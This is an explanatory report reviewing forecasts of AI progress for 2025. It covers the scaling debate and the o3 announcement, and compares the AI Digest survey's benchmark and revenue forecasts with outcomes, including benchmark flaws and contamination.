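# Forecasts of AI progress in 2025: what was predicted, what happened and what the record shows

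## What was forecast for 2025, and where AI stood when the forecasts were made

Researchers, company heads, bloggers and several hundred survey respondents predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025 and what effects that would have. Most of these forecasts date from the last weeks of 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Many included a number and a deadline, so anyone can now check them.

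Some forecasters thought the method behind ChatGPT was reaching its limits, while others thought a new method had already arrived to replace it.

### The scaling dispute

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, get most of their ability from pretraining. During pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the predictions slightly better. Researchers had found that the prediction error falls smoothly as the model, the data and the computing power grow. They called these regularities scaling laws, and companies spent billions because of them. The laws only cover text prediction. It is an extra assumption that a better predictor will also be a better programmer or tutor, though this had held up well from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023).

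By 9 November 2024, the news site The Information had published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, which reported slower improvement in the models underneath products like ChatGPT. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. In Reuters' *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), published on 11 November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, said that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

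Bloomberg's report of 13 November, which NDTV published as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, extended the story to three companies. According to the report, Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which outperformed its predecessor but by less than its size and cost warranted.

Most of this evidence came from anonymous sources, and much of it concerned one model. But the accounts covered three firms, and there was also a little public evidence. By October, Anthropic had removed wording about the coming release of 3.5 Opus from some pages of its website, which it called a marketing decision. The reporting was therefore worth taking seriously as evidence of smaller gains, but people who spoke of a "wall" went beyond what had been reported.

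The most common explanation was a shortage of data. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said at the NeurIPS research conference on 13 December, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Hu and Tong added that chips fail during large runs, electricity is short, and researchers may wait months to find out whether a run worked. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* discussed the data shortage alongside a more troubling possibility, that language models alone would never reach superintelligence, however much text they were trained on, and that impressive test scores had been hiding this.

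The replies came quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that scaling laws were "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that there was no wall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been saying since 2022 that scaling would run out, said in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that the reports confirmed his view. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, took a middle position. He told TIME that scaling alone might be insufficient and that each tenfold increase needs new innovations, but that this does not mean progress slows overall.

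The industry's story had already changed by 18 December, when *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, reviewed the episode. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised the new version, in which model scaling was supposedly dead and "inference scaling" had replaced it. The story had changed within five weeks, which gave readers some reason to be suspicious of it.

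### Reasoning models, and the announcement of o3

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it gives an answer, so it uses much more computing power during inference, the stage at which somebody uses a finished model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model to attract wide notice, in September 2024.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's step-by-step working more useful. The trainers set problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts it so that the steps found in successful attempts become more likely. This is done in addition to pretraining. It offers a way round the data shortage, since a model can generate its own attempts for as long as there are problems to set.

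A second, cruder way to use computing power at inference is to run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, often told audiences that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules, and each hand has a winner. The important open question was whether extra thinking time would help language models similarly, including on tasks without a clear winner.

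OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December, the last of its twelve days of product announcements and three months after o1. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that only safety researchers could apply to use the model, so everyone else had only its scores to go on. On FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of extremely hard mathematics that had been public for six weeks, the best result rose from 2% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems taken from GitHub, OpenAI reported 71.7%.

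The third result got the most attention. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for programs that rely on memory. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

Chollet wrote that nobody could have got these results by throwing more computing power at GPT-4, and he did not think o3 had proved the scaling pessimists wrong about pretraining. On that view, Sutskever was right that scaling up pretraining had run into trouble, even though progress had just jumped. The two claims seem to conflict only if "scaling" and "progress" mean the same thing, as they more or less had for a few years.

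Chollet had speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, guided by a separate evaluator. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), published by Nathan Lambert in his newsletter Interconnects, offered a simpler explanation. It argued that o3 used the same method as o1, scaled up, and got its highest scores by taking a vote over many answers. If that was right, OpenAI had a new way to improve its models and was still at an early stage of using it, which mattered more for forecasting 2025 than any single score.

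There were reasons for caution, and some were better than others:

- The ARC-AGI result was expensive. At ARC Prize's revised prices the 1,024-attempt version cost about $4,560 a puzzle, against roughly $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had also trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles, and a combination of many cheap competition programs had reached 81% on a private set.
- OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from 50 that Epoch held back.
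- The 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified came from the best of five attempts, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. A programmer fixing a real bug doesn't usually get to see which of five patches will pass the hidden tests.
- Almost nobody outside OpenAI had tried the thing. Marcus (2024), in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, called it a carefully curated demo, confined to mathematics, code and one style of puzzle, with no evidence that o3 would be reliable on open-ended problems.

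The last of these seems the strongest. Costs fall, and researchers can rerun a test under stricter rules. But reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer, and a machine can't check a lot of valuable work. Lambert, who was excited about o3 and wrote within a day of the sceptic, also thought it an open question whether better reasoning would help outside checkable domains.

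A third interpretation has held up well. Earlier in December, *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* had argued that progress was becoming "increasingly illegible" because performance had barely changed on everyday tasks but had risen sharply on hard technical problems, where most people would never notice.

### Three things to forecast

The question "how much will AI progress in 2025?" could be about three different things. The first is test scores, such as the best result on FrontierMath by 31 December. The second is effects in the world, meaning revenue, productivity, jobs or harm. The third is the date of a distant milestone, such as AI that can do all the work people do.

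How high benchmark scores will be next year and when machines will reach human level are different questions, but people's answers to them are often related. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters and found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores.

But people with very different views of AI's future can make the same benchmark forecast, as Epoch's own example illustrates. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, thought it as likely as not that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive by about 2031. Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Their crucial disagreement is about how much the benchmarks mean. Suppose both had forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the score had been exactly that. Lifland could count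 it as another step towards machines that automate AI research, while Erdil could say that solving tidy problems with checkable answers was never the hard part. Both forecasts would be correct, but the two would still disagree about AGI as much as before.

Models can also score well on tests without having a comparable effect in the world. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever was still puzzled about why models that did so well on tests did so badly in practical use, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*.

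A milestone forecast can be checked against 2025 when it places the milestone in that year. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus predicted with high confidence that there would be no AGI that year. Most forecasters with short timelines were more careful than Musk, so we can learn much less about their forecasts from a single year.

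### Some terms

A *base rate* is how much a quantity has usually changed in a year, or how often similar forecasts have been right. ARC-AGI scores rose by five percentage points in the four years to 2024, a base rate of a little over one point a year, but forecasts that relied on that rate in summer 2024 were badly wrong by Christmas. Forecasters should still normally start with base rates, but these fail when the method of making progress changes, and people disagreed about whether it was changing.

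A *leading indicator* is a quantity that can be measured now and is expected to change before the outcome of interest. The survey's organisers used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, as a leading indicator of AI speeding up AI research. Scores should rise first if that speed-up is going to happen.

*Resolution* means both settling a question by a rule stated beforehand and the value at which it settles. On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers accepted only one attempt per problem, so o3's 71.7% did not count, and the question eventually resolved at 80.9%. The survey's question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' powers of persuasion could not be resolved, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

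The *median forecast* of a group is the middle one when the forecasts are put in order. For SWE-bench Verified, it was 88%. A single forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. Lifland's median for AGI, which was around 2031, is of this kind.

An *80% credible interval* is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. A forecaster whose interval for the best SWE-bench Verified score ran from 70% to 92% thought there was a one in five chance that the score would fall outside it. If all of a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value, the intervals may well have been too wide, even though the result looks like skill.

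### The releases of 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before o3 was announced and some after. The later answers were generally more bullish. On the day the survey closed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. The main releases after that were as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Model | How people received it |
|---|---|---|
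| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 | Shock that a cheap model, free to download, had come so close to o1; Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day the following week |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Popular with programmers, some of whom complained that it changed more code than they had asked for |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | A disappointment to many, given its high price and modest gains on tests |
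| 16 April | o3 (OpenAI) | Praise for its use of search and other tools, complaints about invented facts; ARC Prize noted that it was not the version tested in December |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Widespread feeling that it fell short of its name; users protested at losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back for subscribers |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | A warm welcome, and reports of a "code red" at OpenAI in response |
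| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Strong praise from programmers, especially for longer jobs |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Treated by much of the press as OpenAI's answer to Gemini 3 |

Orion reached the public as GPT-4.5 about three and a half months after the first reports of its troubles, and its reception matched those reports fairly well. It was a very large model that was better than GPT-4o in some ways, but it didn't improve as much as people had once expected from its size. The reasoning models did much better.

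Still, public reaction is only a rough measure of progress. People disappointed by GPT-5 in August were often comparing it with o3, which they had been using since April. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4, the model its name suggested as the comparison.

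## The AI Digest survey: five benchmarks forecast a year ahead

The AI Digest survey is a better guide than public reaction to how fast AI improved in 2025. AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, wrote eleven questions about the coming year and rules for settling them. Five were about benchmark scores, and the other six were about OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public concern.

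### Who answered

The survey ran for about seven weeks, to 20 January 2025. After filtering the responses, the organisers had 421 respondents, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. All the questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

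Half of the respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, and 90% thought so by 2040. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Epoch left out the word "cognitive" in its write-up and interpreted the definition as covering robotics too.) Three quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

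So the sample was mostly early-career people who follow AI closely and worry about it. They don't represent AI researchers in general, let alone the public. But critics often accuse people with short timelines of being carried away by hype, and several hundred such people gave numerical forecasts in this survey. If the critics were right, those benchmark forecasts should have been much too high. The survey can't show how sceptics would have done, because only about a tenth of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than 2040.

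Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, also had fairly short timelines, and he decided how the questions resolved. He wrote in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of this role.

Other groups gave quite different answers to the same questions. Five forecasters answered *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a copy of one survey question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, and their median of 79.8% was almost exactly right. In February 2025, ten people in a Harvard student group on AI safety answered Metaculus' 2025 version of the question, and their median of 94.2% was 13 points too high. These groups are far too small to show much about who forecasts well, but a survey of 421 people recruited elsewhere could easily have had a different median.

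### What the benchmarks test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster or fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2. Each problem comes with working starter code to improve. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching an engineer's reference solution. Skilled engineers given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and those at the 90th percentile reached 1.22. At the end of 2024 the best AI score was about 0.6, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem and kept the best one. The organisers counted this result because the attempts together cost less than paying people for the same work.

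The software problems in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve open-source Python projects. A system is given the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. The software developers who reviewed the set estimated that an experienced engineer could solve 39% of the problems in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

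Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which players find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. The fastest human teams needed two minutes for the quickest task and almost 25 hours for the slowest. The survey's question was about the version without hints, in which the system has to work out all the intermediate steps itself.

OSWorld consists of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them and typically took about two minutes on each.

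FrontierMath, the benchmark on which o3 had made such a large jump, has several hundred original problems. They typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, and each has an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a matrix. Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, looked at the problems and found them exceptionally challenging.

The forecasts and results were as follows.

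| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was thought to be 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

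This doesn't look like a group that hype had carried away. On benchmarks, if anything, they expected slightly too little.

### Why people disagreed

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so it's hard to know how common each reason was. But the explanations show why people who followed the same news could make very different forecasts.

Many forecasters extended the trend in past scores, so their forecasts depended on which scores they started from. The organisers first listed 55% as the best result on SWE-bench Verified, then added o3's 71.7% several weeks later. Someone who expected the failure rate to halve during 2025 would have predicted about 78% starting from the first figure and about 86% starting from the second. On RE-Bench, the people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 mostly relied on earlier rates of improvement, but their extrapolations differed and they didn't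 always say what data they were using.

Some respondents also expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach about 90% before levelling off, because the scores seemed to be in a period of fast growth. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach saturation, the stage at which a benchmark can no longer be used to tell strong systems apart.

Others judged how hard the tasks looked, which worked badly. Several people thought Cybench looked difficult and gave a low forecast, but Epoch could not see how they got from the difficulty to the forecast. On OSWorld, the optimists thought the remaining obstacles were engineering problems, which companies would solve by assigning more staff. The pessimists thought systems would have to understand what was on the screen, a weak point of language models. Epoch thinks the pessimists overstated their argument, because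 a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Probably few forecasters knew that at the time.

Epoch's analyst had made a similar mistake about FrontierMath. In May 2025, the analyst expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by December and thought that even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could do most graduate-level mathematics should score close to 75%. In practice, the difficulty levels didn't separate the problems that models could do from those they couldn't. Models could also sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument, although the designers had tried to prevent guessing.

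Respondents also tried to predict how AI companies would behave. They thought companies would push scores up quickly on SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic often put this benchmark first in its announcements and some people's jobs consisted of improving the score. On Cybench, they thought a company might prefer not to publish a high score, because it would suggest that its model could carry out serious cyberattacks. These arguments supported forecasts that turned out too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The incentives may well have been real, but they seem to have mattered less than respondents thought.

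The organisers had given an estimated maximum score for each RE-Bench problem. These maximums average 1.82, but some respondents forecast a higher score. They may have thought the estimates were wrong, but Epoch suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, about three weeks after the survey opened. The AI Futures Project noted that 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 afterwards. Comparing the two groups offers a rough natural experiment on how the news affected forecasts, but people chose when to answer, and the early respondents may have differed from the late ones in other ways. The organisers also updated the starting scores in the survey, so the later group had new scores as well as the news.

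Epoch reports that on FrontierMath the median forecast before o3 was "around 30% below" the final result, and the median afterwards was "around 10% too high". These figures are ambiguous because the result, 40.7%, was itself a percentage. The two medians were about 28% and 45% if Epoch meant per cent of the result, or about 11% and 51% if it meant percentage points.

Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o3's 24% had already exceeded the median forecast from before the announcement. That earlier median therefore can't have been 28%, so Epoch must have meant percentage points. This also fits the median of 14% among a handful of people who answered the same question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, apparently before the announcement. Epoch presumably used the same unit in the second half of its sentence, but no other published figure shows whether the later median was 45% or 51%. The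 overall median of 40% is compatible with both.

In either case, the survey's most impressive forecast was partly luck. The overall median was within a point of the result because it combined forecasts that were 30 points too low with others that were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed on 19 December, FrontierMath would have been one of its worst misses.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, had the same experience. She filled in the survey on 13 December, a week before the announcement. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

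The later group started from a higher score and also expected faster progress. Before o3, the median respondent expected the best score to rise by about 9 points in a year, from 2% to 11%. Afterwards, the median respondent expected a rise of about 27 points, from 24% to 51%, if the 51% figure is right. Expecting faster progress seems reasonable, given that a new way of training models had just produced a large gain, but the actual rise from 24% was only about 17 points.

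Some of this overshoot may have come from the starting figure. The 24% was the organisers' estimate, based on OpenAI's own testing, of how well o3 could do without costing more than a person. The final 40.7% came from Epoch's tests, in which o3 never scored higher than about 18.7%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was not the version it had tested in December, which might account for part of the gap. The later group expected the score to slightly more than double. The same growth from 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 40%, so they may have judged the pace of progress correctly but started from the wrong number.

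### Did SWE-bench Verified have a ceiling?

The best score the organisers would accept on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in May 2025, then more slowly to 80.9% by the end of the year.

Epoch doubted the simple explanation that many of the remaining problems were impossible. It cited earlier estimates that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and in its own tests 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

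Brand and Denain had based one such estimate on the 85 of the 500 problems that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard could solve. They examined 40 of these and found 14 that no one could fairly expect a system to solve, because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same proportion held across all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Also applying it to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

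In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of a larger audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, checks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what the description asked for. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

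About 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were faulty, which leaves 418 of the 500, or about 84%. If no system could solve a faulty problem, 84% would be the highest possible score. The survey's median forecast of 88% would then have been impossible to reach, and the systems that scored 80.9% would have been close to that limit.

But models can solve some faulty problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and correctly predicted that the tests would check for it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, which suggests that all of them had been trained on parts of the benchmark. A system that solved all 418 sound problems, plus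 the 31 that GPT-5.2 solved, would score about 90%.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview model, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible. Anthropic ran the test itself, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently verified the figures.

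If the figure is right, the model solved about 470 problems, which must include at least 50 or so of the 82 that OpenAI had called faulty. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. According to hugobowne's summary in *SWE-bench*, Anthropic argued that memorisation did not explain the improvement. But OpenAI found signs of memorisation in models from three companies, including one of Anthropic's, which makes that argument harder to accept.

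Epoch therefore seems to have been right that faulty problems did not cap the scores, though it probably underestimated how many there were. The faulty problems may well have lowered the scores of systems in late 2025 without preventing a stronger system from scoring higher a few months later. If Anthropic's figure is right, the forecast of 88% by the end of December was only a little over three months early.

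Early on, a trader on the prediction market Manifold argued that the result would depend on how many of the benchmark's problems were incorrect. Commenting on *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a version of the survey question, the trader said the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the problems were incorrect, but probably wouldn't if 7% were. OpenAI's estimate was 16%, but the best reported score still passed 90%.

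The question's rules also allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify a score if training on the answers had substantially raised it. But they had resolved the question by January 2026, a month before OpenAI published its audit. Nobody has worked out what the 80.9% score would have been without contamination.

Faulty tests can also make scores too high. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected many fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They reviewed fixes for only 95 of the 500 problems, from three of the twelve projects. Still, even on small and clearly described jobs, passing the tests is easier than producing work that a project would accept.

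### Problems with the other measurements

The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 may also be less accurate than it looks, because the result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. If Gemini had averaged 0.5 on the other two, its overall score would have been 0.95, and if it had averaged 1.5, its score would have been about 1.24. Epoch also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

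The organisers listed the best Cybench score as 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% with o1. This could explain much of the survey's largest benchmark miss. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error. If respondents were thinking in proportions, the growth they expected would have taken 45% to about 80%, only two points below the result. Epoch's explanations for the miss don't include the outdated score. It probably doesn't explain the whole miss, because many respondents didn't base their forecasts on the starting score.

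The 82% result came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had recreated from the original 40. The missing task makes too small a difference to matter here.

OSWorld changed during the forecast period. Greg Burnham of Epoch pointed out that a July 2025 update altered most of its tasks, that the instructions for 10% of them changed again afterwards, and that another 10% depend on live websites. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from two rather different tests. Systems certainly got much better at using computers during the year, but nobody can say exactly how much of the 48-point rise was due to that.

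### The five benchmarks in late 2026

Cybench has little left to measure. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every task in every trial by April 2026, although Anthropic used only 35 of the tasks. The same model scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, according to the vendor CometAPI, compared with 72.4% for students on the original tasks.

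RE-Bench had more room for improvement. The score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, slightly below the strongest human engineers' 1.22 and well below the estimated maximum of 1.82.

SWE-bench Verified is still used but less trusted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed", and Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems because the rest don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later audited SWE-bench Pro too, using a similar combination of automated checks and human engineers.

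FrontierMath also turned out to have faults, and in June 2026 Epoch published an update that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. The forecast of 40% and the result of 40.7% both refer to the uncorrected version. The update included FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2), a new version of the harder fourth tier that Epoch had added in the summer of 2025, after the survey. By September 2026, Epoch had declared even the fourth tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

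## The AI Digest survey: revenue, dangerous capabilities and public concern

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were very close, but their revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Binksmith and colleagues asked them for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's analyst found this the most striking result of the survey.

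The organisers left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because their AI revenue is hard to separate from their other revenue. They included xAI, which had hardly any revenue yet, because it had reportedly been the first to build a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. When xAI later acquired the social network X, they decided to count only an estimate of xAI's AI revenue.

### The outdated starting figure

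The survey page listed recent revenue figures for each company, totaling $4.7 billion. Most of that total was an OpenAI figure from August 2024, three months before the survey opened. Epoch later compiled better figures for the end of 2024.

| Company | Shown to respondents | Corrected figure for end of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.6B (August 2024) | $5.5B | over $20B |
| Anthropic | $1B (projected for end of 2024) | $0.9B | $9B |
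| xAI | $0.1B (November 2024) | left out | no separate figure |
| Total | $4.7B | $6.4B | $30.4B |

The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion. If respondents had started from $6.4 billion and expected the same growth, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.75.

The result was 1.9 times the forecast. That factor is the product of 1.36 for the starting figure (6.4 divided by 4.7) and 1.40 for growth (4.75 divided by 3.4). On a logarithmic scale, which suits errors that multiply, the starting figure accounts for 48% of the miss and faster growth for 52%. OpenAI's finance chief, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), put the company's 2024 figure at $6 billion, and with that number the starting figure accounts for about 60%.

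This calculation assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as the figure for the end of 2024. Some may have noticed the August date and allowed for sixteen months of growth instead of twelve. Growth by a factor of 3.4 over sixteen months is about 2.5 times a year, which fits the many explanations that mentioned revenue growing "2-3×" a year. Applying 2.5 to the corrected $6.4 billion gives $16 billion again, so for any respondents who did this, the whole miss came from their growth estimate. "About half" is therefore probably closer to the maximum share of the miss that the starting figure can explain than to a middle estimate, unless Friar's higher number is the right one.

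### Where the extra growth came from

OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold in 2025, close to the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast. Anthropic's grew tenfold, from about $0.9 billion to $9 billion. With 3.4-fold growth, Anthropic would have ended the year at about $3 billion. That $6 billion difference accounts for most of the $8.6 billion gap that remains after correcting the starting figure.

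Extending the revenue trends shown on the survey page would have produced a forecast that was still too low, but much closer than the median forecast. The page showed Anthropic's annualized revenue at $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, a tenfold rise in about fifteen months. At the same pace, it would reach $6.3 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and continuing that trend for another sixteen months gives about $18 billion. The two projections add up to between $24 billion and $25 billion.

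The page also mentioned OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue over the whole of 2025. The organisers correctly noted that this implied annualized revenue above $11.6 billion by December, but the implied figure was much higher. If OpenAI's annualized revenue rose in a straight line from $3.6 billion in August 2024, it would have to reach about $16 billion by the end of 2025 for the year's revenue to total $11.6 billion. That was the survey's median for all three companies together. With constant percentage growth, it would have to reach about $21 billion.

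There were decent reasons to forecast less than this. Companies raising money have an interest in optimistic projections, and very fast growth rarely lasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very seldom grow by over 100% a year. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, so a forecast of 3.4 for 2025 was a little above the previous year's growth. By the paper's estimate, growth instead sped up to a factor of 4.7, so someone who applied the usual rule that growth slows as companies get bigger would have done worse than the median respondent.

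In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that exponential curves, which assume constant percentage growth, accounted for 99% of the variation in OpenAI's revenue and 98% in Anthropic's. This supports extending each company's trend separately, though it was harder to know in December 2024 than in hindsight that the trends would continue.

Other forecasters also underestimated revenue, as the survey's respondents had. Seven forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), a copy of the survey's question, and their median was $15.7 billion. In February 2025, nine people from the Harvard student group answered Metaculus' 2025 version, and their median was $18.2 billion. The result was in the top quarter of both groups' combined forecasts, above their upper quartiles of $29.8 billion and $26.2 billion. In the survey itself, 111 people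 gave usable 80% credible intervals for revenue, but only 58% of these contained the result, the lowest share for any question with intervals.

### Annualized revenue and yearly revenue

Another possible explanation is that respondents misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole year, which for a fast-growing company is much lower than its annualized revenue at the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue over 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is about half of its annualized revenue at the end of the year.

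The revenue figures are consistent with this explanation. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to that. The survey's $16 billion would have been nearly right as a forecast of yearly revenue.

Cotra had misread the question in this way, but she then realised that it had probably made no difference. She had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualized, by the growth she expected, so her answer was annualized too. Eli Lifland made the same point to Epoch about respondents in general.

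Epoch also read the 33 explanations people gave for their revenue forecasts. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to revenue over the year. The other 22 were too vague to classify, such as those that mentioned extrapolating "previous trends". This is some evidence that most people understood the question, but the 11 clear explanations came from a small share of the 317 people who answered it.

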